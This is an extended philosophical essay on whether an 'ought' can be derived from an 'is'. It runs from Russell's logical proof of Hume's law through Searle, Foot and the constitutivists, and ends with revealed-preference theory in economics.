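The premise of the tea argument is true in the top three rows. The either-or conclusion is true in all three, whatever the ideals are, so the tea argument falls under the exception. The premises of the shooting argument are both true only in the fifth row. If we make World 1 ideal instead, we move to the fourth row, where the either-or premise is false. The premises together are therefore normative, so deriving a normative conclusion from them doesn't violate Hume's law.

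The table also shows that "tea-drinking is not common" does not by itself entail that New Zealanders ought to be shot. Tea-drinking is not common in either the fourth or the fifth row, but it is true only in the fifth that New Zealanders ought to be shot.

The exception also covers an example George Mavrodes published in 1964. If "ought" implies "can", then "I can't be in Rome tonight" entails "It is not the case that I ought to be in Rome tonight". The premise is descriptive and the conclusion is normative. But if no possible world has me in Rome tonight, then no ideal world does either, whichever worlds we choose as ideal.

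The exception may be too broad. Suppose that descriptive premises entail a normative conclusion. Changing the ideals leaves the premises true, and because the argument is valid, the conclusion must stay true as well. So every valid argument from descriptive premises to a normative conclusion falls under the exception, and the theorem doesn't rule any of them out. Humberstone quotes Russell's reply to the charge that her theorem is trivial. She says that Hume's law was always an intuitive principle, so an easy proof counts in its favour.

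A better answer is that the theorem shows what such arguments can't do. If an "ought" follows from the facts, it holds on every moral standard that the facts leave open, so it can't help anyone choose between those standards. Someone who thinks shops ought to sell a smoker his cigarettes and someone who thinks they ought not to can accept the same complete record of his purchases. Neither can deduce a verdict from that record unless the verdict is true on every standard the record leaves open.

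### Who decides which worlds could be ideal

The definition of "normative" depends on which changes of ideal we allow, and people with different moral theories may want to allow different ones. Woods and Maguire, in *Model Theory, Hume’s Dictum, and the Priority of Ethical Theory* (2017), raise this objection against the 2010 proof and a similar one by Daniel Singer. They point out that if we build models with a slot for a favourite octopus, Singer's proof works equally well to show a gap between sentences that depend on which octopus fills the slot and sentences that don't. We can learn about ethics from such a proof only if we have already put the right things in the slot.

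Russell's later proof is open to the same objection. In her models every ideal world is a possible one, so "ought implies can" is true by construction and Luther's position is ruled out. A hedonist might also think that the ideal worlds are, by definition, the ones with the most pleasure. She would allow only one choice of ideal worlds in each model, so the ideals could not change and every "ought" sentence would be descriptive. Woods and Maguire make the reverse complaint in the case of John Searle, who argued that uttering a promise creates an obligation by definition. On Singer's test, Searle's premise about what somebody uttered becomes an ethical claim.

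Russell can reply to the hedonist that a person who thinks the ideal worlds contain less pleasure and more justice isn't talking nonsense. If that is right, a logic for moral argument ought to have models in which that person is correct. But this reply relies on something like Moore's open question argument, so her proof alone can't settle whether moral words have factual definitions.

### "All" from "some", and the future from the past

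Gillian Russell also supports her version of Hume's law by showing that it belongs to a family of similar principles. One of her examples comes from Bertrand Russell, who held in 1918 that no number of particular statements entails a general one.

The Cambridge spies Burgess and Maclean fled to Russia. That sentence stays true in a model however many other spies we add to it. "All the Cambridge spies fled to Russia" is true in a model that contains only those two, but becomes false when we add Blunt, who stayed in Britain.

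Prior's trick also works against the principle that "all" doesn't follow from "some". G. E. Moore belonged to the Apostles, a Cambridge society, so either Moore was an Apostle or all the Cambridge spies were. If that conclusion is general, we have derived a general statement from a particular one. If it is particular, we can add the premise that Moore was not an Apostle and derive that all the spies were. Few people would give up the principle in response.

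Russell proves five such laws in the same way, changing a different part of the model each time:

| Conclusion about | What we change |
|---|---|
| Everything of some kind | Add more things |
| The future | Replace what happens later with another possible future |
| What must be so | Add more possible worlds |
| "I" or "here" | Change the speaker or the place |
| What ought to be | Change which worlds are ideal |

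The exceptions are also similar. If it is raining now, it follows that it will later be true that it rained. This is a conclusion about the future, but no change in the future could make it false. For "I", Russell adapts a story by the philosopher David Lewis about two gods on different mountains, who know every truth that one can state without words like "I". Neither can deduce which god he is. But if all gods live on mountains, each can conclude "If I am a god, I live on a mountain", which is true whichever of them says it.

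### What the proofs leave open

In the 1950s many philosophers took the gap to show that moral judgments are not statements of fact but more like commands. Pigden argues in his 2025 review that Russell's proof doesn't support this view. We can't derive an "ought" from an "is" for essentially the same reason we can't derive the future from the past, and nobody concludes from this that statements about the future are neither true nor false.

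In his 1989 paper, he explains why the gap once seemed to have such large consequences. Many philosophers then accepted some form of verificationism, on which a statement's meaning is tied to the observations that would confirm it. Statements about hedgehogs would then follow from statements about what people see and feel, and only ethics would have a gap. R. M. Hare accepted the gap and concluded that moral judgments differ in kind from descriptions, while Foot denied the gap to avoid that conclusion. If every subject has such a gap, Hare did not need to draw that conclusion and Foot did not need to deny the gap.

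The proofs also don't rule out bridge premises that are necessarily true. Most philosophers think that moral facts supervene on other facts, which means that two cases can't differ morally unless they differ in some other way. If one killing is wrong and another is not, something else must distinguish them, perhaps that one victim had attacked first. It seems to follow that a full enough description of a killing necessitates the verdict on it. Pigden replies that even if a statement linking the description to the verdict is necessarily true, it is not a truth of logic. "Water is H2O" is likewise necessarily true but not a truth of logic.

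This reply protects Hume's law by limiting it to what follows logically. If "entails" means only that the conclusion couldn't be false when the premises are true, a complete description of a killing may well entail that it was wrong. In *Brutalist Non-naturalism and Hume's Principle*, Zangwill (2018) tries to remove the worry that such necessary connections are mysterious if moral properties are distinct from natural ones. Even if the connections exist, a juror who knew every detail of the killing would still have to find out which verdict those details necessitate.

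### Evidence instead of proof

The juror might look for evidence instead of a proof. Sinhababu (2022), in *The Reliable Route from Nonmoral Evidence to Moral Conclusions*, argues that induction can take us from facts about how people form beliefs to moral conclusions. He proposes three stages:

1. Sort beliefs by the psychological process that produces them.
2. Estimate what proportion of the beliefs from each process are true, without assuming that any particular moral belief is true.
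3. Adjust our confidence in each moral belief to fit the reliability of the process behind it.

One way to carry out the second stage is to check how reliable a process is for nonmoral beliefs. Sinhababu imagines Ed, who has paid to have his head frozen after death and expects a future society to revive him. Ed admits that wishful thinking has misled him about sports, investing and love, but says it has never been wrong about freezing his head. He is making a mistake, because wishful thinking's bad record on other subjects is a reason to distrust it on this one. A good record is also a reason to trust a process on a new subject. Galileo's telescope showed distant objects on earth accurately, which was a reason to trust what it showed of Jupiter's moons.

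Sinhababu applies this to moral judgments about large numbers. People asked to mark one million on a line from one thousand to one billion often put it near the middle, though it belongs almost at the start. In another study, people offered a median of $80 to save 2,000 seabirds from an oil spill, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. If one process produces both patterns, people's errors on the number line are evidence that they also misjudge how much harm an oil spill does.

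The other way is to look for contradictions. If a process leads some people to believe that genocide is permissible and others to believe that it is not, we know that at least one of those beliefs is false, even if we don't know which. Sinhababu suggests, as a hypothesis for psychologists to test, that emotion produces most of our fundamental moral beliefs, and that these contradict each other so often that we shouldn't rely on emotion. Introspection, by contrast, is reliable about how loud a sound seems or how bright a colour looks. If introspection also leads us to believe that pleasure is good, and is the only reliable source of moral beliefs, we should conclude that hedonism is probably true.

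None of the three stages needs a moral premise. The third needs a rule about how confident to be, but chemists rely on such rules too. So Sinhababu has a serious answer to anyone who thinks Hume's gap rules out probable arguments as well as proofs.

His own example is less convincing, because it is doubtful that introspection shows that pleasure is good. Loudness is part of the experience of hearing a sound, and pleasantness is part of the experience of a warm bath. But a monk can agree that the bath is pleasant and doubt that its pleasantness is good, without misreporting his experience. We already need a view about what goodness is before we can count "pleasure is good" as a report of experience. Galileo's critics had no comparable reason to think that lenses would stop working when pointed at the sky.

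Contradictions can only give us reason to trust a process less. If emotion produces the two beliefs about genocide equally often, it is no more reliable than a coin toss, and we need some other source to find out which belief is true. Sinhababu's method also works only on moral beliefs that people already have. It can show which of them to trust, but if people acted without ever judging anything good or bad, there would be no beliefs to assess.

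## Promises, living things and agency: later attempts to derive an ought (1964 to the present)

The proofs of Hume's law concern the form of arguments, so they leave open whether an "ought" might follow from facts together with what words mean. The American philosopher John Searle, in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"* (1964), tried to derive one from a few words spoken by a man called Jones:

1. Jones said, "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars."
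2. So Jones promised to pay Smith five dollars.
3. So he placed himself under an obligation to pay.
4. So he is under an obligation to pay.
5. So he ought to pay.

Searle adds premises to link these steps and argues that none of them is a value judgment. Between steps 1 and 2 he adds a fact about English, that anyone who says these words under certain conditions makes a promise, and the premise that those conditions held: Smith was there, both men were conscious and spoke English, and Jones was not joking, hypnotized or acting in a play. He thinks step 3 follows from what a promise is, because someone who promises to pay commits himself to paying rather than just reporting a plan to pay.

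The last two steps need the premise that other things are equal. Smith might release Jones from his promise, or Jones might have an earlier duty that outweighs it. Deciding whether one duty outweighs another often requires a value judgment. Searle replies that we need one only if somebody has a reason why Jones shouldn't pay, and there may be none. In any case, he says, we can move the qualification into the conclusion, which becomes "Other things being equal, Jones ought to pay." This is a good reply, because defenders of Hume's law deny that facts entail even a qualified "ought".

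### Facts that depend on rules

Searle thinks philosophers believed in the gap partly because their examples of facts were too simple. Some facts, such as Smith having brown hair, don't depend on any institution, and Searle calls these brute facts. Jackson having five dollars is just as objective, but it is an institutional fact because it depends on the institution of money. If that institution collapsed, Jackson would just have a piece of paper with green ink on it.

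Searle says such institutions are systems of constitutive rules, which make possible the activity they govern. Nobody could play chess, for example, before it had rules. Rules of table manners are not constitutive, since people ate before they had any. Searle's later article *Constitutive Rules* calls constitutive rules the basis of human civilization.

One constitutive rule of promising is that whoever makes a promise undertakes an obligation. So anyone who reports that Jones promised has already applied a rule about what Jones ought to do. In Searle's baseball example, a fielder tags a runner who has strayed from second base and the umpire calls him out, but the runner stays where he is and explains that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". Searle thinks this is absurd, because the player committed himself to the rules when he decided to play.

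That explanation works for baseball but can't explain why promises bind. Deciding to play is a way of undertaking to follow the rules, and we wanted to know why an undertaking creates an obligation.

Searle foresees the objection that "we ought to keep our promises" is a moral principle. He answers that it is as empty as "triangles have three sides", and that people miss this because they confuse it with the question of whether we ought to have the institution of promising, which he calls an external question. The French anarchist Proudhon's claim that property is theft makes sense only as an attack on the institution of property from outside, since nobody can steal what nobody owns.

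Searle also considers an anthropologist who follows all five steps and concludes only that, according to the Anglo-Saxons, Jones ought to pay. He replies that the anthropologist is making a different argument, and that its failure to produce a real "ought" doesn't show that Searle's own argument fails.

### Hare's objection

R. M. Hare, in *The Promising Game* (1964), concentrates on steps 1 to 3. Together they rely on this rule:

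> Under certain conditions, anyone who says "I hereby promise to pay" places himself under an obligation to pay.

Hare denies that this is just a fact about English. He grants that "in baseball, a player who is out must leave the field" is true by definition, because baseball is the game with that rule. But without the words "in baseball", the sentence tells players what to do, and no definition can do that. He thinks the same is true of the rule about promising, and that Searle overlooks this because "promise" can have two definitions:

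| If "promising" means | "Anyone who says the words promises" | "Anyone who promises is under an obligation" |
|---|---|---|
| Saying the words in the right conditions | True by definition | A moral principle |
| Placing oneself under an obligation by saying them | A moral principle | True by definition |

Searle needs both statements to be free of moral content, but whichever definition he chooses, one of them is a moral principle. Sikora (1975) chooses the second definition. He agrees that someone who has promised has an obligation, other things being equal, but denies that facts alone can establish that anyone has promised.

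Hare imagines a society whose members already have obligations, such as feeding their children, but can't take on new ones just by speaking. Somebody suggests that they start saying "I hereby place myself under an obligation". The others don't understand how saying this could oblige anyone to do anything. To make the phrase work, he has to persuade them to accept a rule that people must do whatever they use it to say they will do. If they accept the rule, they will have a new way to talk, but they will also have to *do* things they didn't have to do before.

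If nobody accepted such a rule, the word "promise" would have no use. But once enough people accept it, others can use the word without accepting the rule. Hare compares a Machiavellian politician, who makes promises while privately denying that he ought to keep them, to an opponent of fox hunting who joins a hunt to help the fox escape. The politician is deceiving people without contradicting himself.

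Searle could answer that the politician is bound anyway. When Pope Alexander VI swore an oath he meant to break, his private opinion of oaths surely didn't release him from it. This seems right, but Hare can explain it differently. He thinks breaking a promise is normally a serious kind of deception, and that anyone who asks whether they would accept being deceived like this will reject a principle that allows it. This is a moral argument, and a definition of "promise" can't replace it.

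We can also test Searle's argument on an institution we dislike. Under the code of duelling, saying certain words to another gentleman counted as a challenge, and a challenge obliged him to fight. If Smith said those words to Jones, steps like Searle's would lead to the conclusion that, other things being equal, Jones ought to fight him. Searle could reply that other things are not equal, since killing people is wrong. But when an obligation is merely outweighed, we usually still owe the other person something. If I miss a lunch I promised to attend because I had to take a child to hospital, I owe my friend an explanation. Jones owes Smith nothing for refusing to shoot at him, and most of us think his only obligation was one according to the code.

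Butchard and D'Amico (2018), in *Searle on Normativity and Institutional Metaphysics*, argue that Searle's argument was not the disaster some critics have thought, and that constitutive connections are central to his view of what the world contains. An account of Jones's day that left out his promise would be incomplete, but so would an account that left out the challenge. A reader could accept a complete account in either case and still ask whether to respect the institution.

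Searle insists that his "ought" is categorical, meaning that Jones ought to pay whether or not he wants to. The rules of promising do apply regardless of his wishes, but so do the rules of chess, and they give nobody a reason to play. So Searle has derived an "ought" within a practice. To get an "ought" that holds outside the practice, we need the premise that people ought to respect it. Hume's example of two farmers who lose their harvests because neither can trust the other gives us a good reason to accept that premise for promising, but such a reason is much harder to find for duelling.

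Searle remarks that we can reject one institution from within others but can't reject them all and still live in a recognizably human way. Even if he is right, a person could escape an "ought" based on any one institution by rejecting that institution. Some philosophers have hoped that an "ought" based on human nature would be harder to escape, because nobody can stop being human.

### Watches and sea-captains

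Alasdair MacIntyre came to human nature by way of politics. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*, he began as a Marxist and worked in the late 1950s on an ethics that could rationally justify condemning Stalinism. The project eventually led him to Aristotle, and to his best-known book, *After Virtue* (1981). There he argues that facts can entail evaluations when they concern something with a function:

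1. This watch keeps very poor time and is too heavy to carry comfortably.
2. So it is a bad watch.

MacIntyre thinks step 2 follows because we can't say what a watch is without saying what it is for. He also borrows an example from Arthur Prior. "He is a sea-captain" implies that he ought to do whatever a sea-captain ought to do. This inference is valid, but we can't learn from it what he ought to do, just as we can't learn what he eats from the fact that he eats whatever every sea-captain eats. To find out what he ought to do, we have to know what sea-captains are for.

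Shipowners and passengers usually have a reason to want a good sea captain, because they need someone to bring the ship in safely. But some functions aren't worth serving. A good thumbscrew causes great pain, and this gives nobody a reason to make one. If "bad watch" means only that the watch is bad at what watches are for, the argument shows only that it fails by that standard. Someone who has retired to an island and never needs to know the time has no reason to mind.

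According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, moral philosophers as different as Hume, Sidgwick, Moore and Hare agreed that nobody can give a functional account of human beings like the one we can give of a watch. MacIntyre thinks earlier philosophers could give one because they understood a man through his roles, as a member of a family, a citizen or a soldier, each of which had a purpose. But "slave" was also a role, and a good slave obeyed his master, so we need some standard besides the roles themselves to say which ones are worth filling well.

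### Wolves that don't hunt

Philippa Foot, who had used the word "rude" to attack the gap in 1958, later looked for such a standard in biology. In *Natural Goodness* (2001) she built on the work of the American philosopher Michael Thompson, who studied how we describe living things. Sentences like "wolves hunt in packs", he argued, describe a life form, the way of living that belongs to a species. Foot thought we judge individuals against such descriptions:

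1. Wolves hunt in packs.
2. Hunting in packs is how wolves get the food they need.
3. This wolf eats what the pack kills but takes no part in the hunt.
4. So this wolf is defective in that respect.

Foot thought moral judgments have the same structure. Ney, in *Bio-Constructivism*, compares cruelty as a defect of character to short sight as a defect of eyesight, and writes that humans ought to be charitable much as oaks ought to have strong roots. People need to rely on one another's word, since few could bring up children or survive an illness alone. So a man who breaks his promises whenever it suits him has a defective will. On this view we don't need Searle's definition to explain why Jones ought to pay.

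A sentence like "Wolves hunt in packs" can be true of a species even if it is false of most of its members. In Thompson's example, a naturalist can truly write that the mayfly breeds shortly before it dies, even though most mayflies die before they can breed. Conversely, if a disease lamed every wolf alive, lameness would be usual but still a defect. So Foot doesn't have to say that whatever most people do is good, and she avoids Hume's complaint that heroic virtue is as unusual as brutality.

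She needs another way to tell which descriptions belong to the life form. For plants and animals, she selects the features that help a living thing to grow, stay alive and reproduce. By this test, a male lion that spared a rival's cubs would be defective, since killing them would help him to leave more descendants. The test makes sense of the wolves, but it would be alarming if we applied it to ourselves. People in many societies have favoured their own group and robbed outsiders, which may well have helped them to survive. A man who refused to join the raid would then count as defective, like the wolf that won't hunt.

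Foot answers that human good isn't limited to survival and reproduction. She doesn't think choosing to have no children makes a person defective, because a life can contain other goods, such as friendship and work. This is much more plausible, but it changes the argument. We could discover what helps wolves survive by watching them, but to leave raiding out of the human life form and put friendship in, we need a bridge premise about which parts of human life are good, and biology doesn't supply it.

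John McDowell imagines a wolf that acquires reason and asks why it should hunt when it can eat without doing so. It might agree that wolves need to hunt together and still see no reason to join them. Foot would reply that reasoning well about what to do is part of living well as a human being. On her view, someone who sees that breaking a promise would be unjust, but still asks what reason there is to keep it, is reasoning badly. An egoist will answer that reasoning well means getting what one wants. Describing how people reason won't settle this disagreement about which kind of reasoning is good, because people reason in both ways.

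Disability raises a further problem. "Human beings can hear" seems to describe our life form as well as "wolves hunt in packs" describes theirs, so a deaf person would have a natural defect. Foot could say that this isn't a moral criticism, since only defects of the will are moral ones, and that a deaf person may live as well as anyone. But Gamester (2026) argues in *Swamp Disabilities* that no available naturalistic account of biological function makes it plausible to treat disabilities as dysfunctions. If so, biology doesn't support the judgment that deafness is a defect, which looked like one of the easy cases, and we should be less confident that it supports the judgment about cruelty. Glackin, in *Three Aristotelian Accounts of Disease and Disability*, thinks judgments of this kind involve values, and criticizes Thompson and Foot from a liberal, democratic standpoint.

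### What anyone who acts is committed to

Foot's standard would bind only human beings, while constitutivists look for one that would bind anyone who acts, human or not. The American philosopher David Velleman thinks that whoever acts aims to make sense of what they are doing. For example, someone who walks into the kitchen and forgets why usually stops until she remembers. Christine Korsgaard, also American, thinks that to act is to make yourself, as a whole person, the cause of what you do. On her view, a man who is simply moved by his impulses isn't the cause of his movements in this sense. To be their cause, she argues, he has to follow a principle, and ultimately that principle has to be Kant's categorical imperative.

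Their arguments differ in detail but share a structure:

1. What someone does is an action only if they have a certain aim or follow a certain principle in doing it.
2. So everyone who acts is committed to that aim or principle.
3. People ought to act in accordance with an aim or principle they are committed to, unless they can give it up.
4. Nobody can give this one up, because nobody can stop acting.
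5. So everyone ought to act in accordance with it.

Step 4 is important here. Under John Broome's rule about means and ends, a prince who can keep his throne only by murder can comply by giving up the throne. Constitutivists look for an aim that an agent cannot give up.

What the aim requires also matters. Velleman's aim doesn't obviously rule out cruelty, because a cruel man who knows that he is cruel may make sense to himself while he hurts somebody. Korsgaard's principle rules out much more, but that makes it harder to believe that nobody can act without following it. A burglar picking a lock, for example, seems to be doing so.

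Korsgaard can reply that action comes in degrees. A bad action is still an action, though a defective one, just as a house that lets in the rain is still a house. *Agency's Constitutive Normativity* describes her norms as having a double nature, since they are supposed both to describe what action is and to tell us how to act. It argues that this is in tension with her view that agents author their own actions. If the burglar only partly authored the burglary, it is unclear why we should hold him fully responsible for it.

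Fix (2026), in *Exceptional Exercises of Constitutive Capacities*, offers a different way to deal with exceptions. A common claim is that whoever acts sees something good in what they do. Yet people sometimes seem to act without seeing anything good in it, like a man who smashes a plate for no reason he can name. Fix takes such claims to be about our capacity to act, which he thinks explains both how the exceptions are possible and why they strike us as odd. A similar approach might help Katsafanas, whose reading of Nietzsche has trouble accounting for people who don't seek resistance to overcome. But the more exceptions we allow, the weaker the case that a person is committed to the aim simply because they acted.

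### Shmagents

David Enoch, in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006), attacks the whole approach. Suppose playing chess requires trying to checkmate the opponent, but I enjoy moving the pieces without caring about checkmate. If you tell me I'm not playing chess, I can agree and say I'm playing "shmess". You would then have to give me a reason to play chess instead, and the rules of chess don't contain one.

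Enoch says the same about agency. A "shmagent" does something very like acting but lacks the aim that constitutivists think every action has. If Korsgaard tells a shmagent that he isn't really acting, he can reply that he never wanted to act and is content to "shmact". Enoch's *Shmagency Revisited* argues that even if acting has an aim of its own, that aim may be as arbitrary as any desire we happen to have. The aim could matter if we had some independent reason to be agents, but then the "ought" would come from that reason and not from the nature of agency.

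Constitutivists reply that a chess player can stop playing while considering whether to play again, but no one can stop being an agent while considering whether to be one, because considering what to do is something agents do. Anyone who seriously asks "Why should I be an agent?" is looking for reasons and preparing to act on them, so they already have the aim they are asking about.

This reply shows that an agent can't ask the question from a neutral position, but not that the aim is worth having. A prisoner who has to play chess every day for the rest of his life can't stop, but he may still wonder why he should try to win. A constitutivist will say that the prisoner is a poor comparison, because he can move the pieces without caring about checkmate, whereas we can't act without caring about the aim of action. But even if we can't avoid caring about that aim, this doesn't show that we ought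 to pursue it, just as a smoker's inability to stop caring about cigarettes wouldn't show that he ought to smoke.

Constitutivists have also had to defend the reply itself. Leffler, in *New Shmagency Worries* (2019), agrees that an agent who tried to become a shmagent would defeat himself, but he thinks this overlooks shmagents who are already outside agency and are considering whether to become agents. Yet if these shmagents really weigh reasons and decide, they look like agents already. If they only do something that resembles deciding, they may not be asking the same question we are.

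Paakkunainen argues in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* (2018) that constitutivists needn't show that anyone has a reason to be an agent, because the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act without one. Similarly, someone who feels pain has a reason to keep her hand out of the fire, even if she has no reason to be a creature that feels pain. This answers Enoch's demand for a reason to be an agent, but not his charge that the aim of agency is arbitrary, because her reason to avoid the fire seems to depend on pain being bad, not just on its being part of her nature.

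### Recent work on inescapability

In *Constitutivism's Plight*, Leffler asks what kind of inescapability would give norms real force. Such norms must meet four conditions: they don't lapse when our desires change, we can follow them, we can break them, and others can criticize us if we do. Leffler tests four kinds of inescapability against these conditions. It isn't enough that people are psychologically unable to stop acting, or that agency is a standpoint they can't help taking up. A version of what he calls plight inescapability, the idea that being an agent is a predicament we are in, does better. This is probably the constitutivists' best option, but meeting the four conditions may not be enough, since Enoch can still ask why the norms of a predicament deserve our respect.

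Hanson (2025), in *How to Be an Epistemic Constitutivist (Without Being a Moral Constitutivist)*, argues that constitutive norms are typically escapable. She separates two kinds of escape that philosophers often confuse. You escape a norm's jurisdiction when it no longer applies to you, as the rules of chess stop applying when you aren't playing. You escape its normative force when it applies to you but gives you no real reason to follow it, as might be true of a rule of etiquette. She thinks escapable jurisdiction is a hallmark of constitutive norms.

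This makes constitutivism look more promising for belief than for morality. If I guess tomorrow's weather for fun, I haven't broken the rule that beliefs should fit the evidence, because a guess isn't a belief. But a murderer can't escape moral criticism by doing something other than acting. If nobody can opt out of morality in this way, the comparison with chess was misleading. A constitutivist could say that agency is the one activity whose norms nobody can escape, but would then have to explain why it is so unlike the examples that made the theory attractive.

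Paakkunainen (2026), in *Disability and Nature-First Constitutivism*, asks how we could know what good agency is. She challenges views that base standards for agents on the nature of agency or of human agency, so her argument also bears on how Foot and Thompson argue. She thinks common negative assumptions about disability distort our idea of what agents can do and which of their differences are defects. Her main example is ADHD. A person who keeps switching between tasks will look like a poor agent if we assume that a good agent makes a plan and sticks to it. We may assume this because we have considered only one sort of agent, and some disabled ways of acting may be compatible with excellent agency.

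This gives us reason to doubt that we can find agency's own standard by reflecting on agents who seem normal to us, though it doesn't show that no such standard exists. Rousseau made a similar complaint about earlier accounts of human nature. Paakkunainen says we may be able to avoid the distortion by questioning the assumptions behind it and looking closely at how disabled people act. She ends with the possibility that there are several forms of agency, in which case different kinds of agents might have different standards.

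### What people do and what they are

Of these arguments, only Searle's begins with something a particular person did. If Jones had never spoken, he would have owed Smith nothing. Foot and Thompson begin with what kind of living thing someone is, and Velleman and Korsgaard with what an agent is. We still have to observe wolves to learn that they hunt in packs, but once we accept this as a description of their life form, we count a wolf that doesn't join the hunt as defective, not as evidence against the description. Constitutivists treat a person who acts badly in much the same way. Because these claims aren't summaries of conduct, they can set a standard for it, but we can't establish them just by recording what people do.

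## From choices to welfare in economics (1932 to the present)

Economists have unusually detailed records of what people do, since every sale has a price and a quantity. The British economist Lionel Robbins (1932) wanted his colleagues to stop presenting moral conclusions as findings of their science. One of his targets was an argument for taking money from the rich and giving it to the poor:

1. The more of anything a person has, the less they value a little more of it.
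2. So the more income a person has, the less they value extra income.
3. So an extra pound is worth less to a rich man than to a poor one.
4. So moving money from rich to poor increases total satisfaction, provided production doesn't suffer much.
5. So the government ought to move it.

Robbins objects to step 3 because it compares two people's satisfactions, while steps 1 and 2 compare only the satisfactions of one person. If we disagree about whether A prefers tea to coffee, we can ask A or watch what he buys. We have no such test for whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000. Robbins says that testing their blood would not measure their satisfaction.

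He concludes that comparisons between people are normative, but being hard to check doesn't make them normative. Nobody can find out what Hume dreamed about on the night he finished the *Treatise*, yet it is a question of fact. A nurse who judges that one patient is in more pain than another also seems to be estimating a fact, though she may get it wrong.

His objection to step 5 is stronger. Even if we could add up satisfactions, economics could not establish whether society is obliged to increase the total. Robbins is just as strict with admirers of the free market. "Equilibrium is just equilibrium," he writes. Economists can show that, under certain conditions, a market satisfies demand as fully as possible, but not that those conditions are desirable.

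Economists can still give advice of the form "If you want to do this, then you must do that", which is also the only kind of advice Weber's social science could offer. A tariff on wheat is wasteful if the aim is to give consumers what they will pay for, but perhaps not if the aim is to have enough food in a war. Robbins imagines a committee of Bentham, Buddha, Lenin and the head of the United States Steel Corporation. He doubts they could agree on whether it is moral to lend money at interest, but thinks they might agree on what happens when the state regulates interest rates.

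### Preference as a pattern in purchases

Robbins let economists ask people what they preferred. In 1938 Paul Samuelson, a young American economist, proposed to rely on their choices alone. According to Hands, in *The Road to Rationalization*, the original aim was to remove mental states such as preference and utility from the theory of consumer choice entirely. Samuelson recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics* (1970), that economists used to claim that people maximize their utility, or satisfaction. When asked what utility was, they answered that people would not have acted as they did unless it maximized their satisfaction. Samuelson thought this amounted to saying "people do what they do", and he wanted a claim that purchases could refute.

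Suppose a shopper buys only apples and pears, and always prefers more fruit to less. On Monday apples cost £1 and pears £2. On Tuesday apples cost £2 and pears £1.

| | One apple and four pears | Four apples and one pear |
|---|---|---|
| **Monday** | £9 (she buys this) | £6 |
| **Tuesday** | £6 | £9 (she buys this) |

On Monday she spends £9 on the pear basket, although the apple basket costs only £6. For the same £9, she could have bought the apple basket and three more apples. She turned that down, so she must like the pear basket at least as much as the larger apple basket, and therefore more than the original apple basket. Economists say the pear basket is revealed preferred to the apple basket. By the same reasoning, her purchase on Tuesday reveals the opposite preference.

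A utility function gives each basket a number, with higher numbers for baskets the shopper prefers. No utility function on which more is better can fit these purchases, because it would have to give each of the two baskets a higher number than the other. A function that gave every basket the same number would fit, but it would fit any other purchases too.

Suppose instead that she buys the apple basket on Monday and the pear basket on Tuesday, for £6 each time. If £6 is all she has to spend, she never turns down a basket she can afford and then buys it later, so her purchases are consistent. One utility function that fits them scores *a* apples and *b* pears as the smaller of *a* + 2*b* and 2*a* + *b*. On Monday a basket costs *a* + 2*b* pounds, so nothing she can afford scores more than 6, and the apple basket scores exactly 6. On Tuesday a basket costs 2*a* + *b* pounds, so again nothing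 she can afford scores more than 6, and the pear basket scores exactly 6.

This function scores the two baskets equally, but we can't conclude that she likes them equally. Scoring baskets by the smaller of *a* + 2*b* and 2*a* + *b* + 1 fits both purchases just as well, and it gives the pear basket 7 and the apple basket 6. Her purchases don't show which basket she prefers, because on each day she could afford only the one she bought.

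In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat showed that a test of this kind works for any number of goods and purchases. One basket is revealed preferred to another if the shopper bought it when the other cost no more, and strictly revealed preferred if the other cost less. Afriat's theorem, which Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) prove in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, is roughly this:

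Some utility function on which more is always better fits a list of purchases if and only if the list contains no cycle. A cycle is a series of baskets in which each is revealed preferred to the next and the last is strictly revealed preferred to the first.

It is easy to see that a cycle rules out such a function, because the first basket would need a higher number than itself. To prove the converse, let $x^t$ be the basket the shopper bought on occasion $t$ and $p^t$ the prices that day, so that $p^t\cdot x$ is what a basket $x$ would have cost. Dziewulski and colleagues show that if there is no cycle, we can find a number $u^t$ and a positive number $\lambda^t$ for each occasion such that, for every pair of occasions $s$ and $t$,

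$$u^s\le u^t+\lambda^t\,p^t\cdot(x^s-x^t).$$

The following function then fits the purchases:

$$U(x)=\min_t\left[u^t+\lambda^t\,p^t\cdot(x-x^t)\right].$$

The inequalities ensure that $U(x^t) = u^t$. If another basket cost no more than $x^t$ on occasion $t$, its term for that occasion is at most $u^t$. Since $U$ takes the smallest term, that basket can't score higher than the one she bought.

In *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests*, Varian (1990) found that 38 consumers departed very little from maximizing a utility function.

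A fitted utility function only summarizes choices. Samuelson remarks that physicists can describe a falling apple as if it were minimizing a certain quantity along its path, though nobody thinks the apple is choosing. Nobody would infer that the path is good for the apple, either. A shopper, unlike an apple, can be better or worse off, but Afriat's theorem makes no use of this. A man who is drinking himself to death may choose with perfect consistency, and a shopper may fail the theorem's consistency test only because she had guests one day and bought what they liked.

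### Commitment, manners and sour grapes

We could bridge the gap by assuming that people choose what is best for themselves. Amartya Sen, an Indian economist and philosopher, attacked this assumption in *Rational Fools* (1977). If knowing that someone is being tortured makes you ill, Sen calls your concern sympathy, and you may feel better for helping to stop it. If it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to act against it, he calls your concern commitment. People who act from commitment may knowingly choose what is worse for them. An economist who treated every choice as evidence of the chooser's welfare would have to conclude that a campaigner benefits from giving up his evenings, even if he does so only from commitment.

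Sen also described sensible people whose choices fail tests of consistency. Someone at a dinner party leaves the last apple in the bowl out of politeness, but would have taken one if there had been two. In another example, you accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would have gone home if he had offered you a choice of tea or cocaine. An observer who records only that you chose tea over going home in one case, and going home over tea in the other, will find a contradiction.

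We can remove the contradiction by describing the options more fully, as "taking the last apple" or "having tea with a man who keeps cocaine". To do this, we have to know something about manners and drugs that we can't learn from the choices alone. We also have to limit which differences count, because if any difference between two occasions makes the options different, nobody's choices ever conflict and everyone passes the test.

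The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster raised a different problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive if a person unintentionally changes it to fit what is available. Rousseau had said much the same of slaves who lose the desire to escape. Asking people often reveals commitment, since the campaigner knows what he is giving up, but it doesn't help with adaptive preferences, because the fox sincerely doesn't want the grapes.

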